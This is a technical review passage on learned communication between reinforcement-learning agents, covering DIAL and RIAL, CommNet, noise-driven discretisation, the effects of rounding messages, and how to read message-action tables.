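An agent that sees a 7 with c = 1 and learns that its partner's digit is even should choose u = 1, because 1 + 1 + an even number is even. This earns 2 points from the larger term. The smaller term then adds 1 if the partner's colour is 0 and subtracts 1 if it is 1, so the agent gets 3 or 1. Knowing the colour would not change the agent's choice, because the larger term always outweighs the smaller one. One bit is therefore enough for the best possible average.

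A pair of agents that has settled on colour can't easily move to parity. If one agent starts sending parity while its partner still reads the bit as colour, the partner's average reward drops from 1 to 0. The reward recovers, and rises to 2, only once the partner has learned the new meaning. This fits Foerster and colleagues' results, in which RIAL hovered around inferior protocols, agents without messages stayed at zero, and DIAL did far better than both.

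### How four bits carry a digit

In multi-step MNIST, two agents each try to guess the other's digit. The digits are grey, the game lasts five steps, and each agent sends one bit per step. The last bit arrives too late to use, so each agent has four useful bits. These give 16 patterns, enough to distinguish all ten digits, whereas three bits would give only eight. Each correct guess at the end adds 0.5 to the team's reward, for a maximum of 1.

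The agents could use ordinary binary, where 6 is 0110, but any of the roughly 29 billion codes that give each digit its own four-bit pattern would work equally well. The receiver also has to remember the early bits, because nothing it does before step 5 earns a reward, so the gradient through its memory matters here. DIAL reached optimal performance, while RIAL failed to learn the task.

To read the code, Foerster and colleagues sampled 1,000 episodes and plotted the bit that agent 1 sent at each step against the digit it saw. They conclude that each agent learned to encode and decode digits in binary. The plot shows only how one agent encodes digits. The evidence for decoding is the score, because the partner's digit is random and the bits are the only source of information about it. Agents that keep guessing correctly must therefore be using the bits. The score does not show how the receiver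 combines them, or whether it needs all four for every digit. For example, if only one digit has a pattern starting with 11, the receiver can ignore the last two bits for that digit.

### How much did the gradient contribute?

The four-prisoner riddle gives the clearest comparison, because it tests the gradient between agents and shared weights both separately and together.

| | Separate weights | Shared weights |
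|---|---|---|
| RIAL | no better than no communication | about the same as DIAL with separate weights |
| DIAL | about the same as RIAL with shared weights | best |

Each ingredient helped on its own, and they worked best together. Shared weights were also crucial for reaching the best protocol in the digit games. In the hats riddle, too, agents learned much worse with separate weights, even though no gradients passed between them. One likely reason is that separate networks have to arrive at the same protocol independently.

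The comparison between RIAL and DIAL doesn't completely isolate the effect of the gradient, though, because DIAL's messages are also real numbers with added noise during training, while RIAL's are discrete and sometimes chosen at random. Foerster and colleagues found the noise essential, but RIAL has no equivalent, so the noise's effect can be judged only within DIAL. The number of runs is also unclear, so it's hard to say how reliable the smaller differences are.

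### CommNet and messages that stay continuous

Other researchers were passing gradients between agents at the same time. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, introduced CommNet, in which agents exchange lists of real numbers and never convert them to bits. Each agent j has a hidden state h, and receives the average of the other agents' states:

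cⱼ = (1/(J − 1)) Σ hₖ, summed over all agents k other than j

where J is the number of agents. Each agent combines this average with its own state to get a new state, and the team can repeat the exchange several times before anyone acts. Because the message is an average, agents can join or leave without any change to the network. Sukhbaatar and colleagues say openly that the team can be seen as one large network.

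In the lever game used to test CommNet, the program picks five agents at random from a pool of 500. Each knows only its own number and must pull one of five levers, and the score is the share of levers that somebody pulls. CommNet scored 0.94 when it learned from reward, against 0.59 for agents without communication. That baseline is weak, since choosing levers at random would score 0.67, but CommNet's improvement over random choice is still large.

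A harder test was a road junction on a grid with up to ten cars. Each car sees only the cells next to it and either advances or brakes, and a single collision within 40 steps counts as failure. The table lists failure rates for two kinds of network and for a harder layout with four connected junctions.

| | Simple feedforward network | Network with long-term memory | Four junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
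| No communication | 20.6% | 9.4% | 26.9% |
| Discrete symbols, learned from reward | 15.8% | 8.4% | 28.2% |
| CommNet | 2.2% | 1.6% | 22.5% |

The pattern resembles the one between RIAL and DIAL, but CommNet's messages also carry far more information than a single symbol, so the gradient may not fully explain the difference. On four junctions, the gap between CommNet and no communication was smaller than the variation between runs. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that many messages were close to zero, which suggests that the cars mostly stayed silent unless they had something useful to send.

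Later work has tried to get similar results with less communication. On the hard version of the junction task, Kapoor and colleagues report that their best agents, which learn short discrete messages, earned rewards near −2. Competing methods that sent 100 to 10,000 times as much data scored between −10 and −20.

### Learning without gradients between agents

Eccles and colleagues added the two training terms described earlier to RIAL. The speaker's extra loss is

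−λH(m) + (H(m | x) − H_target)²

where H is entropy, x is the speaker's history and λ is a weight. Minimising the loss makes the speaker use all its symbols while tying each one more closely to the situation. Simply maximising the mutual information between messages and history worked badly, so the researchers aimed for a moderate amount of randomness, usually about half the maximum entropy.

For the listener's term, a second network output estimates the listener's action probabilities without messages. The loss is minus the total difference between these estimates and the listener's actual action probabilities. Neither term specifies what the messages should mean. They only get the agents to use the channel, so that training on the ordinary reward has something to improve.

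In the treasure hunt, one agent can see treasure at the bottom of a tunnel but can't reach it, and the other can reach it but has to search for it. A run counted as successful if it beat the best of 50 runs without communication. The share of successful runs was 28% with neither term, 84% with only the speaker's term, 64% with only the listener's and 94% with both. But many teams learned only a limited protocol. In a typical run, the finder reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel, and if it wasn't, its partner had to search the others.

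Eccles and colleagues also checked that the listener responded to the messages. After 100 steps, they replaced every message with the symbol most closely linked to one tunnel. In the typical run, the collector reached that tunnel after 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when they left the messages alone. This is more direct evidence than the digit plot, because the researchers changed the messages themselves. The experiment shows that agents can learn to communicate without shared gradients, but it doesn't show which approach is better, because they did not compare their method with DIAL.

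### Traffic lights and network defence

Researchers have also tested DIAL in more practical simulations. *Learning to Communicate with Reinforcement Learning for an Adaptive Traffic Control System* (Vanneste, de Borrekens and colleagues, 2021) assigned an agent to each of two neighbouring sets of traffic lights. The agents exchanged five real numbers per step and never converted them to bits. The reward was based on waiting time, and values closer to zero were better. Over five runs, DIAL's best average reward was −1,555, against −1,986 for agents that learned separately without messages. The paper reports this as an 8% improvement, but its own figures give 22%.

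The researchers then blocked communication between the trained DIAL agents by always sending the message that stands for an empty road. This made little difference in light traffic, where the fixed message was nearly right. The agents did worse as traffic increased, and in the heaviest traffic they did worse than agents that had never communicated, so the messages were affecting behaviour. The experiment shows that sharing information helps, but it doesn't show that DIAL is the best way to learn how, because it included no RIAL agents.

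In *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Contractor, Li and Al Mallah (2025) used DIAL with one-bit messages to defend a simulated computer network, with each agent watching one part of it. They compared DIAL with QMIX, which has no messages but uses information about the whole network in training to combine the agents' separate value estimates. Scores are penalties, so closer to zero is again better.

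| Game | DIAL | QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, 95% of attacks detected | −4.9 | −4.2 |
| Simple, 50% detected | −8.2 | −7.3 |
| Simple, 50% detected, messages unlock an action | −6.4 | −7.1 |
| Extended, small network | −3.6 | −7.8 |
| Extended, small network with ordinary users | −18.4 | −32.7 |
| Extended, large network | −26.4 | −43.4 |

DIAL was slightly behind in the first two games and clearly ahead in the extended ones. But in every game that DIAL won, receiving a message also unlocked the "analyse" action, which a defender could otherwise use only after detecting a threat itself. QMIX agents send no messages, so they would not get this access. Some of DIAL's lead may therefore come from the unlocked action, regardless of what the bit meant. Contractor and colleagues observed some useful warnings in the simple games, such as warnings about port scans in another part of the network,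 but no consistent code. Adding more bits did not help.

### Messages about plans

Some researchers doubt that agents should have to invent a protocol from scratch. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025) had two agents find two goals on a grid where each agent saw only nearby cells. In one version, each agent sent a single bit whose meaning it had to learn from reward. In the other, each agent used a learned model to imagine its next three steps and sent a summary of that plan. On a 10 × 10 grid, agents succeeded 30.8% of the time with the single bit and 99.9% with plans. On a 15 × 15 grid, the rates were 12.2% and 96.5%. Agents without messages scored 0% on both grids.

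The result is weak evidence about DIAL because the single-bit agents learned from reward without a gradient from the receiver, which makes them closer to RIAL. Chauhan and Bera also object that the two kinds of message were not the same size, and they describe the size of the plan message as unknown. Hill and colleagues list settings that give the plan message eight symbols with eight options each, which makes it 24 bits long, compared with one bit for the other kind. Two agents with 200 steps could also sweep a 10 × 10 grid and find the goals without communicating, so the 0% baseline probably reflects poor learning more than a need for messages.

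More bandwidth alone would not have helped the single-bit agents. When Hill and colleagues gave them larger messages, almost every version ended with a success rate below 1%. The single-bit agents also made little use of the messages they sent. On a small grid where both agents saw everything, replacing every message with 0 lowered the success rate only from 89.4% to 88.6%, even though one agent seemed to respond clearly to the messages, moving up 13.5% of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.5% after a 1.

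### DIAL as a baseline in 2026

Chauhan and Bera ran the most careful recent comparison, giving every method two bits per decision and 25 runs. The learned message in their two-arm task, described earlier, came from a version of DIAL that used vector quantisation, which replaces each message with the nearest of four learned vectors. They also tested the original DRU and a variant called ST-DRU, which sends discrete bits during training but computes the gradient from a smooth function.

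| Method | Drone and vehicle | Two arms |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written message | 0.999 | 0.936 |
| RIAL | 0.998 | 0.691 |
| ST-DRU | 0.998 | 0.486 |
| DIAL with the original DRU | 0.991 | not tested |
| DIAL with vector quantisation | 0.983 | 0.562 |
| Training terms from Eccles and colleagues | 0.931 | not tested |
| No message | 0.000 | 0.494 |

The drone task is too easy to rank the methods that learn to communicate, since they all succeed more than 90% of the time. The 0% success rate without messages also exaggerates the value of communication, because the vehicles trained that way learned to stand still. A simple program that drives to one sector and looks around succeeds 24% of the time.

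In the two-arm task, RIAL was the only learned method that clearly beat silence when agents started from scratch. This is the reverse of the 2016 result, but it doesn't show that RIAL is generally better. The ranges for RIAL and the quantised version of DIAL overlap, and the test didn't include the original DRU. Chauhan and Bera also trained every method with PPO, whereas DIAL was designed around Q-learning. The result does show that a gradient from the receiver doesn't guarantee a useful protocol.

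Their third task shows that some benchmarks can't test communication. Two simulated humanoids carried a box by fixed handles, and only one could see where it had to go. Teams succeeded at least 99.9% of the time with or without messages, because each humanoid could sense through the box where the other was heading. Too little training can also make a channel look like a failure. One channel with a success rate of 0.38 reached 0.98 after 13 million steps.

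## What is lost when a continuous message is cut at a threshold?

Cutting a message at zero keeps its sign and discards its size. Outputs of 0.1 and 5 both become 1, while −0.1 becomes 0, even though 0.1 is much closer to −0.1 than to 5. The effect of this loss depends on whether the receiver gets the binary message or only a researcher does.

A deployed DIAL team reduces each message to 0 or 1 before the receiver gets it. The receiver can't use anything the threshold removed, so the reward falls if that information mattered. In other systems, the receiver gets the real number, and a researcher rounds it afterwards to make the messages easier to read. This rounding doesn't affect the agents, but the researcher may describe a cruder code than the one the agents use. For example, the traffic lights in the previous section exchanged real numbers, so listing their messages as 0s and 1s would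 leave out part of what each agent received.

### A code with three values

Suppose a sender uses three outputs equally often to tell a receiver what to do.

| Sender's output | Meaning | Cut at 0 | Cut at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | stay | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | turn left | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | turn right | 1 | 1 |

Three equally likely values carry log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. After a cut at 0, the message is 0 a third of the time and 1 two thirds of the time, which leaves

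−(1/3) log₂(1/3) − (2/3) log₂(2/3) = 0.92 bits

If the channel cuts the message at the threshold, a receiver that gets a 1 can't tell left from right. It has to guess, so it acts correctly at most two thirds of the time.

If only the researcher makes the cut, the receiver still acts correctly every time. But in the researcher's records, half of the 1s lead to a left turn and half to a right turn, so the receiver seems to choose at random. Moving the cut to 2 also leaves 0.92 bits but merges "stay" with "left" instead, so recovering the whole code takes two cuts.

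A sender that used only 1 and 4 would look even worse. Both outputs are above zero, so they would be read as the same message, and a code that carries 1 bit would appear to carry none.

Rounding cannot add information about what the sender saw. So if the rounded messages clearly depend on the situation, the original messages did too, but the originals may have depended on it even when the rounded messages show no sign of this.

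### Why noise pushes messages to the extremes

DIAL's threshold does little harm if the sender has already learned to keep its outputs far from zero, and the DRU includes noise to train it to do this. Suppose the sender outputs a in one situation and −a in another, with equal probability. The receiver's best guess is based on the sign of what arrives, which is wrong whenever the noise carries the message across zero. With the usual noise of σ = 2, the probability of this for a positive output a is the probability that a normal variable falls more than a/2 standard deviations below its mean.

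| Sender's output | Chance that noise changes its sign | Chance that the receiver gets more than 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | not applicable | 14% |
| 1 | 31% | 27% |
| 2 | 16% | 46% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 92% |

Moving the two outputs from ±1 to ±5 cuts the receiver's mistakes from 31% to 0.6%, so the gradient from the receiver's error pushes the outputs apart. This push weakens as the outputs move outwards and few mistakes remain.

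Training without noise doesn't create this pressure. Outputs of 0.1 and −0.1 reach the receiver as 0.525 and 0.475, and a network can learn to tell these apart. In the prisoners' riddle, Foerster and colleagues found that the outputs of agents trained without noise gathered around the centre, while those of agents trained with noise split into two groups. A threshold works much better on the two groups, because a small change in an output near the centre can flip the bit.

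The logistic function stops the sender from getting around the channel's noise by using bigger numbers. Without it, outputs of 0, 100, 200 and 300 would be easy to tell apart with σ = 2, and one "bit" would carry four meanings. The logistic function turns 100, 200 and 300 all into 1, at least to the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. This leaves the sender a limited range, and the noise limits how many separate values fit into it.

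### How much can one noisy number carry?

To work this out exactly, we need the probability density of the received message m̂ for a given output m. Let x be the output after the noise, so x is normal with mean m and standard deviation σ, and m̂ = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Solving for x gives

x = log(m̂/(1 − m̂))

and its slope with respect to m̂ is 1/(m̂(1 − m̂)). The density of m̂ is the normal density at x times this slope:

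P(m̂ | m) = 1/(σ√(2π) · m̂(1 − m̂)) · exp(−(log(m̂/(1 − m̂)) − m)²/(2σ²))

The version that Foerster and colleagues printed has three errors. It puts σ under the square root, reverses the sign of the logarithm, and leaves out the 2 in the exponent. The reversed sign has the most visible effect. For an output of 5, it changes the median received message from the correct 0.993 to 0.007. Leaving out the 2 gives noise with σ = 2 the spread of noise with σ = 1.41. The printed probabilities also add up to 1 only when σ is 2.

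The same appendix gives a rougher estimate of the channel's capacity. The usable range is the set of outputs that the logistic function maps to between 0.01 and 0.99, which run from −4.6 to 4.6. That width is about 9.2, which the appendix rounds to 10. The estimate is that the channel can reliably carry "two bits" if σ = 2 and neighbouring values must be six standard deviations apart.

That must mean two values, which is one bit. Two bits would need four values separated by three gaps of 12, for a range of 36. Even two values don't quite meet the standard, since a single gap of 12 is wider than the range, but they work well enough in practice because an output of 4.6 changes sign only about 1% of the time. Later in the appendix, Foerster and colleagues say that for σ above 2 only two options are reliable and the channel in effect carries one bit.

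With σ = 0.5, the required gap shrinks to 3, so four values fit, at roughly −4.6, −1.5, 1.5 and 4.6. The channel can then carry two bits in training but only one after deployment. The three-value code above would also work at this noise level, because a receiver that split 1 from 4 at their midpoint would misread either one about 0.1% of the time, compared with 23% at σ = 2.

### When agents put too much into one bit

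Foerster and colleagues call this over-encoding, and they tested when it happens in the game where two agents guess each other's digit. They used noise levels of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 and games of two to five steps, which allow one to four useful bits. After 50,000 epochs, the researchers divided the agents' performance with real bits by their performance in training, averaging over three runs. A ratio well below 1 means the agents relied on information the threshold removed.

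With σ = 0.5, the ratio was about 0.7 when the agents had one bit and above 1 when they had four. Four bits are enough to distinguish ten digits, so the agents gain nothing by using extra levels within each bit. With one bit, they have a strong incentive to use extra levels, because two messages let the receiver name at most two of the ten digits correctly, for a score of about 20%. If the sender uses four levels in training, the score can reach 40%, but it drops back to 20% or less once the threshold merges the levels in pairs. A team that used the four levels perfectly would have a ratio of 0.5.

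More noise prevented over-encoding even where over-encoding would have raised the training reward, and without noise the messages did not become discrete. The right amount of noise therefore depends on the task. Foerster and colleagues used σ = 0.5 for their main result on the five-step game, where the agents had all the bits they needed, but that setting would have been a poor choice for the two-step game.

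Rounding can't add information, so a ratio above 1 probably occurs because deployment also removes the noise. The ratio therefore combines a gain from removing noise with a loss from rounding, and a small loss could go unnoticed. It also doesn't measure how good the protocol is, since agents that learned nothing would score the same before and after rounding, for a ratio of 1.

### Noise makes signals binary without DIAL too

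The effect of noise does not depend on passing gradients between agents. *Communications that Emerge through Reinforcement Learning Using a (Recurrent) Neural Network* (Shibata, 2017) describes an experiment from 2005 in which a sender and a receiver learned separately, each from its own reward. Both were on a ring. The sender could see where the receiver was but couldn't move. It sent two real numbers, one after the other, and the receiver then had to reach the sender in a single move.

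Agents trained without noise succeeded, but their signals varied irregularly with the receiver's position, and the agents had trouble when noise was present. When Shibata added noise during training, the signals became almost binary. The two numbers then worked as a two-bit code for which quarter of the ring the receiver was in, which was precise enough for a successful move. The design did not require the agents to use two values. Shibata doesn't think noise alone explains why human language is discrete, but the result shows that noise can be enough to turn a continuous signal into a simple code.

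Messages can also become discrete without noise. *On the Spontaneous Emergence of Discrete and Compositional Signals* (Lan, Chemla and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2020) trained agents with a noiseless channel that carried two real numbers. The sender had to point out an object by one of ten descriptions, such as the biggest or the darkest, and in some versions the receiver saw a different set of objects. The messages for different descriptions overlapped before training but formed separate clusters afterwards, one for each description. Clusters found by an automatic method matched the descriptions almost perfectly in seven of eight versions of the game.

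Messages can be clearly discrete and still be badly suited to a threshold at zero, because clusters don't have to lie on opposite sides of it. The clusters Lan and colleagues found are therefore compatible with the noiseless DIAL agents' messages being near the centre. Cutting both of Lan and colleagues' numbers at zero would give only four possible messages for ten descriptions, so at most 2 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify a description would survive.

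### Training the receiver on bits

Another way to avoid a mismatch is to give the receiver bits from the start of training. The difficulty is that a threshold has no useful slope, so the algorithm must borrow one from somewhere else. Vanneste and colleagues compared five methods:

| Method | What the receiver gets in training | Where the gradient comes from | What the receiver gets in use |
|---|---|---|---|
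| DRU | a noisy number between 0 and 1 | the same function | a bit set by the sign |
| Straight-through estimator | a bit set by the sign | a straight line with slope 1 | a bit set by the sign |
| Gumbel-softmax | a noisy number between 0 and 1 | the same function | a random bit |
| ST-DRU | a bit set by the sign after adding noise | the DRU's training function | a bit set by the sign |
| ST-Gumbel-softmax | a random bit | the Gumbel-softmax | a random bit |

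The straight-through estimator computes the gradient as if the threshold were not there. The Gumbel-softmax treats Logistic(m) as the probability of sending a 1 and, during training, replaces the random choice with a smooth approximation. A setting called the temperature controls how smooth the approximation is. For a single bit at temperature 1, the formula reduces to the logistic function of m plus random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.8, so in training it is very close to the DRU. The main difference is that the Gumbel-softmax still chooses the bit at random after training, so an output of 2, which the DRU always turns into a 1, becomes a 0 about 12% of the time.

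The researchers tested these methods in two kinds of game. In the matching games, each agent gets a number, sends one message to the others, and then says whether all the agents got the same number. The reward is the number of agents that answer correctly. In the navigation games, an agent must reach a landmark that only its partner can identify, and scores closer to zero are better. Some navigation tests replaced Q-learning with COMA, a method that uses a central network to evaluate each agent's actions. All scores are averages over five runs.

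| Task | DRU | Straight-through | Gumbel-softmax | ST-DRU | ST-Gumbel-softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, 3 agents, 4 numbers (maximum 3) | 2.92 | 3.00 | 2.69 | 2.94 | 2.91 |
| Matching, 5 agents, 256 numbers (maximum 5) | 4.60 | 4.97 | 4.59 | 4.67 | 4.76 |
| Matching with flipped bits (maximum 10) | 9.90 | 5.14 | 9.89 | 9.91 | 9.84 |
| One speaker, one listener | −22.3 | −32.2 | −21.5 | −30.0 | −24.2 |
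| The same with COMA | −13.1 | −23.5 | −14.1 | −13.3 | −15.2 |
| One speaker, several listeners, with COMA | −29.3 | −26.8 | −19.6 | −19.5 | −26.8 |

The straight-through estimator performed best and learned fastest in the ordinary matching games. With 256 numbers, it came close to the maximum after 5,000 training iterations, while the other methods only began to improve after 15,000. It adds no noise, so even a tiny output gives a reliable bit, and its senders' outputs stayed below 0.5 on average. The other methods add noise, which makes the messages more distinct but slows learning, because the senders' outputs first had to grow to around 2.

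The straight-through estimator failed in the game with flipped bits. Ten agents each got one of two numbers and sent three bits, and half the time the channel flipped one of those bits at random. A good code sends 000 for one number and 111 for the other, so the receiver can still go by the majority after a flip. The methods with noise all found codes that worked about 99% of the time. The straight-through agents scored 5.14 out of 10, barely above the 5 expected from guessing. Their messages were the same for both numbers, even before any bits had flipped.

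In the DRU and ST-DRU agents' learned codes, flipping a single bit could not turn a message for one number into a message for the other. The two Gumbel methods had a few overlaps, probably because they still choose bits at random after training. Vanneste and colleagues suggest that noise helps senders explore different codes, which is plausible, but they did not test it directly, for example by giving the straight-through agents another way to explore.

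*An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues, 2022) had already reported the first four tests in this comparison and concluded that no method was best everywhere. The researchers then added three tests with COMA, including one in which both agents spoke and listened and all the methods worked, and recommended ST-DRU as the only method that never failed. The earlier conclusion still seems safer, because ST-DRU scored −30.0 in the speaker and listener game with Q-learning, much closer to the worst score than to the best, and did no better than silence in Chauhan and Bera's two-arm task in 2026.

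### Rounding messages after training

The largest losses occur when nothing in training has prepared the receiver for rounded messages. In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023) connected image-recognition networks so that one could send another a message identifying which of 64 pictures it had been shown. The message was a list of 16 or 64 real numbers, and training included no noise. Average accuracy was 95% to 99%, depending on the set-up.

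The researchers then rounded every number to 0 or 1 without retraining the agents. Accuracy fell nearly to the level of guessing, 1 in 64, wherever they put the threshold. Random noise with a standard deviation of only 0.05 lowered accuracy by 22%. By comparison, rounding at 0.5 would cause errors with a standard deviation of about 0.29 if the numbers were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The rounded messages may still have contained information about the pictures. Six bits are enough to tell 64 pictures apart, and these messages had at least 16. The experiment shows that this receiver couldn't use them, perhaps because it had never seen similar messages. A new receiver trained on the rounded messages might have done much better, but Mahaut and colleagues don't report trying this.

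They trained other agents with a discrete channel from the start, using the Gumbel-softmax and 256 symbols. Accuracy was 78% for pairs with the same kind of vision network and 71% for mixed pairs, far above guessing but well below the continuous version. However, one of 256 symbols carries only 8 bits, so the comparison also reflects a much smaller message.

Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2022), in *Emergent Quantized Communication*, got nearly the opposite result from a similar experiment. They also trained agents on real numbers and rounded the messages only afterwards, but they mostly used 100 numbers with ten levels each. With the largest number of choices in each game, the receiver's accuracy was the same as, or within 0.01 of, that of agents that had trained with rounding:

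| Game (single-word messages) | Rounding in training and use | Rounding in use only |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial objects | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Images | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Identifying a sentence | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Identifying a sentence's topic | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The main difference is probably how coarse the rounding was. With ten evenly spaced levels, the error on each number is small, and a long message gives the receiver many other numbers to rely on. When Carmeli and colleagues used only a few levels, agents trained without rounding did worse than agents trained with it. Two levels could still work almost perfectly in the artificial-object game, but only with long messages and rounding during training.

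Agents can also learn how finely to round. The method of Kapoor and colleagues, described earlier, penalises long messages, so agents can save bits where precision isn't needed. In one test, a speaker told a listener which of six squares on a grid was the goal. The speaker used an average of 0.25 bits for the most common goal, which came up 51.5% of the time, and 16 bits for the rarest, which came up 0.3% of the time. The listener always reached the goal, but the average message was 4.75 bits long, and numbering the six goals would have needed only three bits. Kapoor and colleagues attribute part of the excess to lack of practice with rare goals, since the speaker saw the rarest one in only 52 episodes.

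In harder games, learned precision usually did better than straight-through rounding to a fixed number of bits. In the hardest version of a predator-prey game, learned precision raised the success rates of two existing communication methods by more than 155% and 75%. Fixed rounding was competitive in a few cases, including one in the harder traffic game.

Discrete messages can have advantages beyond saving bandwidth. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) reports similar accuracy for discrete and continuous messages, but 5 of the 20 continuous training runs collapsed, compared with none of the discrete ones. The discrete messages also had a clearer structure. Setting one part of a discrete message to zero caused damage that was more concentrated on a single property of the object, with a selectivity score of 0.81 against 0.72 for continuous messages. Forcing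 agents to use symbols can therefore make their code easier to analyse, as long as they have trained under that constraint.

### How to check whether a cut is safe

The simplest check is to plot a histogram of the messages before rounding. Two narrow groups, one on each side of the threshold, are a good sign. Three groups, or two groups on the same side, mean that the cut merges messages the agents may be treating differently. A single broad hump means that tiny differences will decide which side many messages land on. A separate histogram for each situation the sender can be in helps, since two meanings can overlap in a combined plot. When a message has several numbers, plotting them one at a time can miss clusters that are visible only when two or more are plotted together.

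A researcher can then move the threshold and repeat the analysis. If the messages lie near −5 and 5, any cut between −3 and 3 gives the same bits. In the three-value example, moving the cut from 0 to 2 changes which meanings are merged, so a researcher who tried both would notice the problem. This check is not enough, because a code can depend on small differences within a group, which a cut between the groups would not reveal.

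The most direct of the three checks is to give the receiver the rounded messages and measure the team's reward. It is the only one that measures discretisation error, the performance lost through rounding. To separate that loss from the effect of noise, the team should be tested with noisy real-valued messages, as in training, then with noiseless real-valued messages, and then with bits. Suppose it scores 0.80, 0.90 and 0.85 respectively. The loss from rounding is 0.05, the difference between the noiseless real-valued messages and the bits, even though the team scores 0.05 higher with bits than under training conditions. The agents should follow the same rule for choosing actions in every test, because random exploration also lowers the score.

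The rounded message must also be on the scale the receiver was trained on. A receiver trained on messages of −4 and 4 may respond badly to 0 and 1, even if the code has only two meanings. Lan and colleagues avoided this by replacing each message with the average of ten messages from the same cluster. In the version of their game with ten objects visible to both agents, the receiver picked the right object 63.4% of the time with these averages and 63.8% with the original messages, so position within a cluster mattered very little. In the one version where the clusters were unclear, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 29.4% because the grouping had removed information the receiver needed.

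Lan and colleagues also moved a message step by step from one cluster to another and found that the receiver's choices changed fairly abruptly. This kind of test locates the boundary the receiver uses, which is a better place for a researcher to cut than zero or the midpoint of a histogram.

If the reward collapses after the messages are rounded, training a new receiver on the rounded messages can show why. If the new receiver does well, the messages still contain the information needed for the task, but the old receiver couldn't use it. If the new receiver does badly even after thorough training, the rounding probably removed some of that information.

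When only the analysis uses rounded messages, researchers can also run it on the original numbers, as Farooq and Iqbal (2026) did in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. They built decision trees to predict the actions of simulated drones. The trees matched 97.9% of the actions for drones that exchanged discrete symbols. For two systems with real-valued messages, which the researchers first sorted into 128 clusters, the trees matched only 84.7% and 86.3%.

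Farooq and Iqbal say that continuous messages lose information at the cluster boundaries, but this loss can't explain most of the gap between the decision trees' predictions and the agents' actions. Trees that used the original numbers matched only 85.1% of actions, and changing the number of clusters made little difference. Another possible cause is the difficulty of describing a response to 64 real numbers with a series of yes-or-no questions.

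## What does a table of messages against actions show?

A message-action table counts how often each message occurs with each action. Making one requires only a log of what the agents sent and did, not access to their networks. The counting is simple, but several choices affect what the result means.

### Building the table

The researcher first runs the trained agents and records every message and action. Exploration should be off, because random actions weaken the pattern. Suppose a receiver with two actions follows a one-bit message perfectly except when it explores, with ε = 0.05. It then takes the wrong action 2.5% of the time, and the mutual information drops from 1 bit to 0.83. Unger and Bruni (2020), in *Generalizing Emergent Communication*, similarly removed randomness from the messages. Their sender normally sampled its messages, but for the analysis they used the most probable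 message each time.

Real-valued messages must be sorted into groups before they can be counted, with the risks described in the previous section. In DIAL, a message sent at step t reaches the receiver at step t + 1, so it must be paired with the receiver's action at t + 1. Suppose a sender reports a fresh coin toss at every step and the receiver copies the report as soon as it arrives. A table that pairs messages and actions from the same step will have about a quarter of the cases in each cell and a mutual information of zero. Pairing each message with the receiver's action at the next step raises the mutual information to 1 bit.

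Matching messages to actions is harder when agents send and act at different rates. Gupta, Hazra and Dukkipati (2020), in *Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Emergent Communication*, trained traffic lights that broadcast a message every second but changed their signals only every five seconds. Several messages come before each action, and the researcher must decide which to count. In one of Unger and Bruni's set-ups, the sender sent only one message in an episode of up to 64 steps, so that message had to be matched with a series of actions.

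A receiver with memory may also act on a message several steps after receiving it. A researcher can build a separate table for each delay, but should report all of them, since the best of ten tables will look good partly by luck.

### Rows and columns answer different questions

Suppose a robot receives a one-bit message at each of 1,000 steps and then brakes or drives on.

| | Brakes | Drives on | Total |
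|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Message 0 | 264 | 696 | 960 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the probability of an action after a given message. The robot braked 90% of the time after a 1 and 27.5% of the time after a 0. Dividing by the column total instead gives the probability that a given action followed a particular message. Only 12% of the times the robot braked followed a 1.

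Row percentages help predict the robot's next move from its messages, while column percentages show what share of its stops followed a warning. A reader who confuses the two could wrongly conclude that 90% of stops followed a warning. Published tables should also include the counts, because 90% of 40 cases is much weaker evidence than 90% of 4,000.

### Why "confusion matrix" is a loose name

People often call such a table a confusion matrix, a term from testing classifiers. If a program sorts photographs into cats and dogs, its confusion matrix compares the program's answers with the correct labels. The diagonal holds the correct answers, and the other cells hold the mistakes.

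The agents invent their own messages, so no message has a correct label. If 90% of cases are on the table's diagonal, the opposite code would swap the two rows and put only 10% there, though the team would do just as well. Mutual information is the same for both codes because it sums over all the cells regardless of their order.

The diagonal is meaningful only after the researcher matches each message to an action. There are two ways to do this with two messages and two actions, and 24 with four of each. Picking the best matching after seeing the data makes the result look better than it is. Even if messages and actions are unrelated coin tosses, the better of the two matchings always puts at least half the cases on the diagonal. Choosing the matching on half the episodes and measuring it on the rest is safer. Some tables have no diagonal, because there are more messages than actions or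 because several messages lead to the same action.

### Whose action, and whose observation?

In *Mastering emergent language*, Mul, Bouchacourt and Bruni (2019) studied a Guide that sent messages to a Learner, which had to find and move objects on a grid. Each message had two words, chosen from a vocabulary of three, so nine messages were possible. For one pair of agents, the researchers made three kinds of table, comparing the Guide's messages with its own actions, the Learner's actions and the target object's position. They used 500 episodes that the agents had not trained on.

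| Message compared with | What the table measures | Name of the score |
|---|---|---|
| the sender's own action | how well the message predicts what the sender does | speaker consistency |
| the receiver's action | how well the message predicts what the receiver does | instantaneous coordination |
| the sender's observation | how well the message reflects what the sender sees | mutual information of message and observation |

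Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, give the same formula for speaker consistency and instantaneous coordination:

Σ p(m, a) log [ p(m, a) / (p(m) p(a)) ]

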